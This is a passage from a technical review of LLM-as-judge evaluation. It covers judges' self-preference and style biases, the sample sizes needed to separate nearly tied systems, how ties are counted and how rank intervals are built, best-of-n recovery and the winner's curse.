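4. For a baseline, each model also compared pairs of equally good answers by others, one of which was the designated target. The bias is the rate in step 3 minus the rate at which the model picked the target both times.

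Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the answers of others, and three had no clear preference. More capable models were no fairer. At one extreme, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. At the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

The baseline averages over answers from many models, so it can't remove a judge's preference for a feature that is unusually common in its own answers. If LongCat writes longer answers than most models and scores long answers higher regardless of which model wrote them, the method counts this as self-preference. The definition of equal quality also depends on two judges whose scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.66. Three human experts sorted a sample of the hardest cases, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 80% of pairs. The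 direction of the largest biases is probably right, but their causes are less certain.

LongCat ranks itself too high, and the effect on the ranking is the same whether it identifies its own answers or just gives their style higher scores. This error is limited because only 9 of the 45 pairs in a ranking of ten systems include the judge's own model. Even if the judge moved itself from last place to first and ordered the other nine correctly, Kendall's tau with the correct ranking would be 0.6. An evaluator can avoid the error by choosing a judge that isn't among the systems being compared.

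Whether a model appears to favor its own answers can depend on whether researchers compare scores or rankings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had a panel of models judge one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the rest of the panel did, and the gap was largest for the two GPT judges, Terra and Sol. But Terra also gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, by 0.75 on average. It still ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers, evidently because it scored those even more harshly. Its scores for its own answers would therefore not reveal the self-preference that appears in its rankings. The study compared Terra with other judges, so it doesn't establish that Terra rates its own answers higher than a doctor would.

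Other recent tests found no significant self-preference on average. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated their own and each other's selections. Seven gave their own selections higher ratings on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After an adjustment for quality, no significant self-preference remained on average across the judges. Individual judges still varied a lot, and some may have favoured themselves while others did the opposite, so an evaluator who uses one judge needs to know how that judge is biased.

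*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used a stricter control on answers from three models. For each question, it took each judge's preference among the three answers and subtracted first the preference in the human ratings, then the average remaining preference of judges from other families. The second step removes any preference that all judges share, which subtracting the human preference alone would leave in. The largest remaining effect was 0.035 of a standard deviation, well within chance. This result shows that self-preference isn't universal, but with only three families, it can't establish whether other judges favor their own answers.

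### Systems that resemble the judge

Leaving the judge's own model out of the ranking may not be enough, since a judge may also favour its provider's other systems, as Opus and Sonnet did in Han and Kim's study. Developers also train new "student" models on text written by an existing model. Li (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour a student when the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training text. This bias is hard to spot because a student may come from another company and have an unrelated name.

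A judge can also resemble a system in how it does the task. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, studied search systems that take 100 passages found by keyword search and put the most relevant ones first. Seven of the systems used a language model. For comparison, the researchers built six "oracle" rankings from human relevance labels, one with the passages in the ideal order and five with deliberate errors. Gemini models then judged the relevance of the passages. The table gives some of the results for 2019 queries, on a scale where 1 is best.

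| Ranking method | Score from human labels | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal order | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Ideal order with one swap (third-best and third-worst) | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| FLAN-UL2, an older language model | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Keyword search only | 0.51 | 0.71 |

According to the human labels, the four best oracles beat every language-model system, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the judge, ranked all seven language-model systems above all six oracles. Its tau with the human ranking was 0.08 over the 14 methods, so it reversed 42 of 91 pairs. Among the oracles alone, it reversed only 3 of 15. The judge ordered methods of one kind fairly well but compared the two kinds badly, as one would expect if its bias was similar within each group and different between them.

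Part of the reversal may be due to the experiment's design, though the experiment can't show how much. The oracles are scored against the same labels they follow, including any mistakes in those labels. A second group of human assessors would disagree with some of the labels, so they would also give the "ideal" order less than 0.89. There is other evidence of favouritism, though. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the search system that used Gemini 1.5 Flash significantly higher than the similar one that used FLAN-UL2, for both the 2019 and 2020 queries. The human labels showed no significant difference in either year.

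Balog and colleagues also tested whether the judge gave higher ratings to text written by a language model. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages for 4,000 query–passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the new versions no higher than the originals. The more likely explanation is that the judge and the language-model systems assess relevance in similar ways. This similarity would put a search method with a different approach at a disadvantage even if its users were happier with the results, and changing the style of the text would not fix it.

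### Length and formatting

Style matters more when the judge grades whole answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer used Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long. A fair judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the plain or shorter one. The last column converts the formatting score into a win rate, counting each tie as half a win.

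| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards Markdown | Win rate of the Markdown answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 55% |

The length scores come from only 50 pairs and can be off by up to about 0.28 either way, so the two negative values could easily be chance. The preference for Markdown is much clearer. Readers might have good reason to prefer a formatted answer, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. Two people and 30 pairs are a small sample, but most of the gaps between them and the judges are large.

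A bias this large could easily decide a comparison, but it affects a ranking only if the systems format their answers differently. When a developer compares two versions of one model, self-preference should affect both about equally. But if the new version writes longer answers with more bullet points, the judge may score it higher only because its style changed.

GPT-4o looks almost neutral in Soumik's test, but its choices were much less stable in a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, described in EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases when the researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists, and changes in length reversed 36.6% of its choices. The contrast may be partly due to the different measures. In Soumik's score, a preference for Markdown on one item and against it on another cancel out, while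 a reversal rate counts every change. GPT-4o may therefore react strongly to presentation without consistently favouring one kind, which would add more noise than bias to a ranking.

People have preferences about style too. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a leaderboard based on users' votes, length and formatting strongly influenced the votes. A judge that shares these tastes will seem unbiased when an evaluator compares it with such votes, and a judge that ignores style will seem biased. Scale AI deals with this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form, with *d* for the difference in length between two replies, the model becomes

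$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_A - x_B + \gamma d)}}$$

The program estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the strengths *x*, and the ranking uses only the strengths. The same adjustment works for a judge's verdicts. But it can overcorrect, because some answers are longer for a good reason. When Soumik truncated answers, leaving them incomplete, all five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. A model that treats all extra length as style would take away some of the credit the complete answers deserve.

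Newer judges do better on some of these biases. The order of the answers, which often changed verdicts in 2023, had almost no net effect on Soumik's judges, with bias scores of 0.04 or less. For length, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers, and the highest bias was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. Since even this small model from 2024 showed so little bias, the low values may be due more to the test than to better judges. The paper also warns against extending the result to other grading instructions and tasks. Recent evidence on self-preference is mixed. Some tests found none and others found it in every judge, and all of them date from the second half of 2026 or shortly before.

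## What happens when systems are nearly tied?

Two systems are nearly tied when the gap between them is small compared with the noise or bias of the evaluation. Detecting such a gap takes many examples, even with a grader that isn't biased toward either system.

### How much the gap shrinks

In the error model for pass/fail grading, a system with true accuracy *a* gets an expected score of *Ja* + (1 − *c*), where *J* is Youden's J and *c* the specificity. If the grader has the same error rates for systems A and B, the constant drops out of the difference:

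$$\text{measured gap} = (Ja_A + 1 - c) - (Ja_B + 1 - c) = J(a_A - a_B) = Jd$$

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) derives the same result. It therefore recommends choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which increases with J.

The cost of a smaller gap shows up in the sample size. Suppose that A's true accuracy is 80% and B's is 78%, and that each system answers its own random items. A test at 5% significance detects the difference 80% of the time if the number of items per system is

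$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

where *p* is the expected score, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With true labels, *n* is about 6,500. A judge with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity has a J of 0.5, so it gives the systems 65% and 64%, and *n* rises to about 36,000. Halving the gap quadruples the number, and the rest of the increase comes from the scores being closer to 50%, where they vary more. Both systems also have to answer all the extra items, and a cheap judge doesn't make that any cheaper.

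Testing both systems on the same items lowers these numbers, because an easy or hard sample moves both scores together:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired analysis in general because it adds statistical power without requiring more data. If only A is right on 7% of the items and only B is right on 5%, the gap is still two points, but the other 88% of items, where both are right or both are wrong, no longer add noise.

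| Items needed per system | True labels | Judge with J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each system | 6,500 | 36,000 |
| Same items for both | 2,350 | 31,800 |

Pairing helps the judge much less because the judge adds its own errors. If its errors on the two answers are independent, it gives them different verdicts 37.5% of the time even when both are right or both are wrong. If it misreads a question and misgrades both answers in the same way, those errors cancel too.

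*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked this kind of calculation on real results. For three pairs of open models 6 to 10 points apart, it computed the number of items needed for 80% power and drew repeated samples of that size. The paired test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. Many comparisons use far fewer items than they need. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models and found no significant difference between any two of the top five on a set of 500 items.

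Equal error rates are also hard to verify when systems are this close. In the example, the judge measures a one-point lead for A. If the judge's sensitivity were 76.3% for B instead of 75%, that lead would disappear. Detecting a difference in sensitivity that small would take more than 17,000 correct answers with trusted labels from each system, while comparing the systems directly takes only 6,500 trusted labels per system.

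### Do errors on close pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that errors on close pairs do little harm to the overall ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, A wins 52% of the time, so a verdict for B is almost as likely as one for A. If A's score is 3 higher, a verdict for A is 20 times as likely as one for B, so a verdict for B strongly suggests a mistake. Common tests of judges, such as agreement with people or consistency when the answers are swapped, give all pairs equal weight. Their results therefore depend heavily on close pairs, where even a good judge is inconsistent.

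But a surprising verdict doesn't necessarily move the ranking further than an expected one. When all competitors meet equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks them by number of wins, and flipping any verdict moves one win from one competitor to the other, whether the two are close in strength or far apart. Brocai and Becker argue more convincingly that errors on pairs that are far apart add up because they nearly always take wins from the better competitor, while random errors on close pairs go both ways and mostly cancel.

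Brocai and Becker illustrated this effect by simulating judges that all agreed with simulated human verdicts on exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in which comparisons they disagreed on. The more a judge's disagreements involved pairs of systems that were far apart, the worse its ranking was. At higher levels of agreement, the judges' rankings differed less, so the effect matters most for weak judges.

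They then tested six small judges on two collections of 200 texts each: school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and student essays with human grades. The judges compared each pair of texts in both orders, and a verdict counted as consistent if the same text won both times. The table shows results for three of the judges on the reading passages. "Close" is the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in the human ratings, and "far" is the quarter with the largest. The last column is the Spearman correlation with the human ranking.

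| Judge | Consistent, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Gemma gave contradictory judgments on most pairs but still ranked the passages about as well as GPT-5.4 nano. Across all twelve combinations of judge and collection, consistency on far pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25 and not significant. With only twelve points, however, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The evidence for the far-pair result is therefore much stronger than the evidence that consistency on close pairs is uninformative.

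These rankings covered texts of widely varying quality, and swapping two neighbours in them hardly affects the correlation. Leaderboards often have many systems of similar quality at the top, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more there. In Arena's (2026) text ranking of 22 November, the first of 427 systems led the fifteenth by 34 points, so it would win about 55% of votes between them. It led the second by 7 points, so it would win 51% of votes between those two. Detecting that 7-point lead with 80% power would take about 19,000 votes between the two systems, or 77,000 verdicts from a judge that reversed one vote in four.

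When systems are nearly tied, a few verdicts can decide which one ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang et al. (2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena. They deliberately removed the most influential votes, and losing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. Rankings from LLM judges were neither more nor less fragile overall than those from crowd votes.

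A consistent bias in a judge can also decide which systems rank highest. A judge that picks the longer answer whenever two are equally good may rank systems well when they differ widely in quality. But it would rank the top systems partly by length, because many pairs of their answers are equally good.

### When the reference cannot separate them either

If two systems are nearly tied, the reference may rank them in the wrong order. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, took this into account in a test of 11 search systems on four collections of queries. GPT-4.1 rated the relevance of every document that any system retrieved, and each rating counted for all the systems that retrieved that document. This pooling reduced the number of ratings by 66%. It should also reduce the harm from GPT-4.1's errors, because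 two systems that return the same document share its rating, right or wrong.

Nelson and colleagues used the judge to rank the systems by the quality of their first ten results, then compared the order of each pair with the order from published human labels. They report that the two orders differed for 27 of 220 pairs, although their results table adds up to 29. To test how stable the human-label order was, they resampled the queries 10,000 times. For 20 of the 27 pairs, that order reversed in more than 5% of the samples. They treat these 20 disagreements as noise in the human-label ranking and conclude that the judge preserved 97% of the orderings.

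That conclusion favors the judge, because a pair counts as noise even if the human labels put the same system first in 94% of the draws, which is fairly good evidence that the judge was wrong to prefer the other. For pairs that are closer still, the labels can't show which system is better, so agreement or disagreement with them isn't evidence of the judge's accuracy. The share of pairs the judge orders correctly, counting only those the labels can settle, would be more informative.

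Noise also explains the disagreements better on some collections than on others. On TREC-COVID, where biomedical experts wrote the labels, the judge reversed 12 of 55 pairs. Nelson and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement partly to the experts' specialised criteria, and more queries would not remove that difference. On FiQA, a collection of finance questions, the judge and the labels picked the same best system under all four measures of search quality. Where they picked different systems on TREC-COVID and on Natural Questions, a collection of general queries, the labels' own order of the top two was unstable, reversing in more than 40% of the draws.

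### What counts as a tie

An evaluator also has to decide how a judge should handle two answers it can't rank. Han and Kim's judges could answer "tie", but an evaluator can also make the judge choose in both orders and count a tie only when the two choices contradict each other. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method with four small open models, on pairs of passages that people had graded differently for relevance to a query. The models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, they chose the passage people had graded higher 85% to 93% of the time.

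Accuracy can be misleading when it excludes ties. On the 2019 queries, Qwen3-8B was right on 51% of all pairs, wrong on 4%, and gave contradictory verdicts, which count as ties, on 45%. Llama 3.2 3B was right on 58%, wrong on 10%, and gave contradictory verdicts on 32%. Excluding ties, Qwen's accuracy is 93% and Llama's is 85%. But if each tie counts as half a win for both sides, a measured lead depends on the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones. That difference is 47 points for both models, so Qwen's only advantage is slightly less noise.

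A contradiction doesn't show that the two passages are equally good. Yu and colleagues' models contradicted themselves on nearly a third of the pairs in which one passage was among the best and the other was irrelevant. In about three quarters of all contradictions, the model assigned a probability above 95% to each of its two incompatible choices. Forcing the model to choose in only one order would hide the contradictions, and if one system's answers always came first, it could turn them into wins for that system.

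Ties also need a place in the ranking model. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow them, so evaluators commonly enter each as half a win and half a loss. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) considers it more natural to use a model that includes ties, such as Davidson's. With *D* for the difference in strength, the formulas in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) give

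$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{D/2} + e^{-D/2} + \nu}$$

The program estimates both the systems' strengths and ν, which sets how common ties are. If ν is 1, equally strong systems tie in a third of their comparisons, while systems that differ in strength by 3 tie in 18%. Frequent ties are therefore evidence that two systems are close in strength.

How ties are counted can change the order of close systems. Suppose that X beats a common opponent on 45% of items, loses on 25% and ties on 30%, while Y wins 62%, loses 38% and never ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives X 60%, which puts it behind Y. Dropping ties raises X's score to 64% and puts it ahead. An evaluator should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

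### Instructions that produce more ties

Judges also declare ties more often when evaluators tell them to ignore superficial features. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested this with citations. When told simply to choose the better response, GPT-5.5 preferred an answer with added citations to one with the same content in 86% of comparisons on one dataset. A strict instruction correctly turned all of these preferences into ties.

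Zhao and colleagues then tested pairs with a real difference. Both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting argument. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. The table shows how often each judge did so under increasingly strict instructions. The last column shows results for a two-call method in which the judge first reduces each answer to a fixed list of facts, reasoning steps and gaps, then compares the lists.

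| Judge | Choose the better | Ignore citation style | Correctness first, then support | Tie if both are correct | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 97% | 43% | 52% | 96.5% |

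Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The collapse under the strictest instruction is unsurprising, since judges were told to ignore missing support. The previous column is more informative because judges were asked to use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker, yet Claude, DeepSeek and especially Gemma often called a tie.

A rising tie rate can have different causes. A tie is correct when two answers have the same content and reasonable when people can't separate a borderline pair either, but it loses information on the pairs with a missing step. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting ties separately for each of these cases, which requires some pairs of known quality.

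The two-call method restored the lost distinctions but cost more than five times as much as a single call. The first call also lists missing support, so that call may already do much of the judging. Grading more items may be cheaper. If Claude misses 28.5% of the real differences, equally often for both systems, about 40% more items would restore the precision of a comparison between two close systems.

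Grading more items would not remove a grader's preference for citations. Zhao and colleagues also ranked four versions of a question-answering system, two of which gave the same full answers, one with citations and one without. Under the plain instruction, GPT-5.5 scored the version with citations at 98% and the one without at 67%. With two calls, both versions scored 83%.

### Reporting ties

A numbered list hides near ties unless it also shows how uncertain each rank is. Arena publishes a *rank spread* beside each system's rank. The spread's best rank is one plus the number of systems whose confidence intervals lie entirely above this system's. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other systems whose intervals extend above the lower end of this system's. In a November 2026 version of Arena's ranking that excludes tied votes, the leader scored 1550 ± 13 and the third system 1533 ± 8.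 Their intervals overlap, so the leader's spread ran from 1 to 3. The tenth system's ran from 4 to 20.

Overlapping intervals are a cautious sign of a tie. If the errors of the first and third systems are independent, the margin of error for the difference between them is √(13² + 8²), or about 15 points. The gap is 17, so a direct test would separate them. On the other hand, testing many pairs produces some false differences by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, construct rank intervals in a way that deals with both problems:

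1. Compare each system with every other one, using a paired test on the same items.
2. Apply Holm's correction, which demands stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.
3. Set the system's best possible rank to one plus the number of systems that are significantly better.
4. Set its worst possible rank to the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) uses a simpler method, which redraws the items many times and reports the range of ranks each system takes. This works badly when systems are tied, which is when a range is most needed. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), such intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no systems were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals from paired tests still contained them 98% of the time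 when there were ties. If five systems are exactly equal, any of them could rank first or fifth, but the redrawn samples resemble the original one, so a system that was lucky in the original tends to stay near the top.

The width of an interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, all the models were clearly distinguishable, but that result applies only to this exact test. When they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth.

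Some evaluators report groups instead of intervals. In *Don't Pass@k*, models with overlapping intervals can share a rank, which produced five tied groups on each of four mathematics contests. Such groups can be awkward to define because system A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, avoids this by reporting only the group of systems that are indistinguishable from the leader. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) marks the order of each pair as resolved or unresolved.

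With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin, such as two points of accuracy, below which a difference doesn't matter. A cheap grader shrinks the measured gap between systems, so the margin has to shrink in proportion. For a judge with a J of 0.5, two points of true accuracy correspond to one point of measured score. If the judge might also favour one system by up to 1.5 points, a measured lead must exceed 2.5 points plus the sampling error to show that the true lead is more than two points.

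## Does a cheap grader pick the same winner?

People use graders to make at least three kinds of decisions. A company may use one to choose which of several systems to buy. In best-of-*n* selection, a program generates several answers to a user's prompt and shows only the one that the grader scores highest. A developer may release a system only if its score reaches a fixed level.

A grader has to get different things right for each of these decisions. A grader used to choose a system has to put the right one first, but the order of the rest doesn't matter, and its errors on single prompts can cancel over the whole test. A grader used to choose an answer has to order the answers to that one prompt, so its errors can't average out over many prompts. A grader used to pass or fail a system has to score accurately near the pass mark. If it ranks every system correctly but scores them all ten points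 too low, it will fail good systems.

### What a wrong choice costs

*Regret* is the true quality of the best candidate minus that of the candidate the grader picks. *Recovery* measures how much of the possible gain over a random pick the grader achieves. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, defines it as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

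where each *Q* is the average true quality of the picks. Recovery is 0% if the judge does no better than chance and 100% if it always finds the best candidate. "True" quality here means quality according to the reference.

Suppose that a judge picks the second-best of four answers:

| True quality of the four answers | Regret | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.89, 0.70, 0.69 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.20 | −27% |

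Top-choice agreement counts picking the second-best answer as a failure in both cases, though the pick loses almost no quality when the two leaders are close. When one answer is far ahead, the second-best scores lower than a random pick does on average, because a random pick has a one-in-four chance of being the 0.90 answer.

When a grader chooses between two systems, noise alone does limited harm, because it mostly reverses small gaps. Suppose that the measured gap is right on average and has a standard error of 2.5 points. The expected regret is the true gap times the chance of choosing the wrong system:

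| True gap | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 42% | 0.21 points |
| 1 point | 34% | 0.34 points |
| 2 points | 21% | 0.42 points |
| 5 points | 2% | 0.11 points |
| 10 points | under 0.01% | under 0.001 points |

The expected regret peaks at a little over 0.4 points and then falls. The regret from bias has no such limit, and a grader biased towards the worse system by eight points can cause a regret of almost eight points, however many items it grades. In Balog and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash's search results above the ideal order, which gave a regret of 0.14 on the human labels.

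### Choosing the best answer to one prompt

Landesberg tested best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The four answers to each prompt came from Llama models. Three were from the same 70-billion-parameter model, two with the same instructions and one with different instructions, and the fourth was from a 405-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The reference was a quality score that an earlier project had stored with each answer. Landesberg did not recalculate it from votes, so the results show how well GPT-5 matches the stored score, even if that score is flawed.

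GPT-5 picked the best answer for only 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice. Its recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). Yet over all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, which many developers would consider good enough.

The overall correlation is misleading because prompts differ in how good their answers tend to be. If one prompt gets four good answers and another gets four poor ones, a judge whose scores reflect only this difference will correlate with the reference but can't identify the best answer to either prompt. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, the correlation was only 0.27.

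The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_J B_R} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{W_J W_R}$$

*B* and *W* are the shares of variance between and within prompts, for the judge (*J*) and the reference (*R*). With Landesberg's figures, the within-prompt term is 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or only about 0.06 of the total 0.47. Best-of-4 selection depends on this term alone, because it compares answers to the same prompt.

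If scores were normally distributed with no ties, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, *r*. An answer that the judge scored one standard deviation above the prompt's average would, on average, be *r* standard deviations above average in true quality. Picking the highest-scoring answer would therefore achieve a share *r* of the gain from picking the best one. This predicts a recovery of 27%, six points more than GPT-5 achieved.

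Ties explain part of the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on the 100-point scale and gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in 66.5% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the reference. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the final pick was partly random. Landesberg simulated coarser scales at a fixed level of noise, and recovery fell from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 steps and 40.8% with five. The small drop at 20 steps suggests that GPT-5's tendency to give similar answers the same score mattered more than the number of steps.

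On a sample of 500 of the prompts, Landesberg compared five other judges:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge's overall correlation was higher than its within-prompt correlation, and judges with weak within-prompt correlations recovered little of the possible gain. Another test used GPT-5.2 as the reference for two cheaper judges. GPT-5-mini, at a seventh of the price, recovered 52% of the possible gain. GPT-4.1-nano, at one thirty-fifth of the price, recovered 2%, although its overall correlation was 0.49.

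The low recovery isn't limited to the stored scores. On 512 maths prompts with an answer key, recovery was only 30%, even though most of the variation was between answers to the same prompt. The choice of candidates also affects recovery. Each of the 5,000 prompts also had a deliberately bad answer, which the main test left out. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, though GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the good answers.

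Landesberg limits the warning to choices within a prompt, since a judge this weak may still rank whole systems well.

### Does comparing the answers directly help?

If GPT-5 can tell two answers apart but gives them the same score, asking which is better should help. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had already scored separately:

| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
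| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

GPT-5's separate scores were tied on 3,662 pairs for which the reference had a winner. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of them and reached 78.5% accuracy, so it could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores didn't reflect.

The 61.2% can't be compared with the 21.0% from the main test. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and the pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which the judge almost always got right. It's a coincidence that separate scoring recovered about 21% in both tests. The pair results show only that direct comparison beats separate scoring when there are two candidates.

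With four candidates, pairwise comparisons lost their advantage over separate scores in a small test where the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from separate scores, and the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% from comparisons and 79.8% from separate scores. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparisons did better, recovering 51.3% against 20.7%, but hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons, so the evidence on best-of-4 is mixed. GPT-5's recovery from separate scores also ranged from about 21% to 80% across these tests, so a developer can't assume that a published figure will hold for their own prompts.

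More candidates also give a judge more chances to go wrong. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) took records of AI agents doing research and inserted a known fault into copies. Judges picked the original from among four to seven faulty versions less often than they scored it above a single one. A judge that scores the original above any one faulty version 80% of the time may score it above all five such versions as little as 33% of the time. The high best-of-16 scores that Subramanian reported for decision models came from an easier task, since several of the 16 answers could be correct and the judge had a reference answer.

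### The winner's curse

Even when a grader picks a good candidate, the winning score is usually too high. Each measured score is true quality plus an error, and a candidate with an error in its favor is more likely to come first. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It happens even with a perfect grader if the test has a limited number of items, and a noisy grader makes it worse.

Suppose the candidates' true scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 3 points, and independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of 4. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If they are normally distributed, the highest of four measured scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations, or about 5 points, above the mean, and the highest of sixteen is 1.77 standard deviations, or about 9 points, above it. On average, only 3²/5², or 36%, of the winner's measured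 lead over the mean comes from a higher true score.

| Candidates | Winner's measured score | Winner's true score | True score of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 | 72 | 73 |
| 16 | 79 | 73 | 75 |

With more candidates, the winner is better, but its score rises faster than its quality, so the score overstates its quality by about six points instead of three. Recovery is 60% in both cases, the same as the correlation between measured and true scores (3/5). Errors that all the candidates share, such as those from an unusually easy set of items, don't affect which one wins.

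Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much 14 leaderboards overstate the winner's score. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded that model's score on the full test. After they scaled the results to the full number of tasks, the estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest figure came from a test that ranked 81 models on only 50 tasks.

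SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks and 173 entries. Two systems tied for first at 79.2%, which is an estimated 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points, so some of those records may have been luck.

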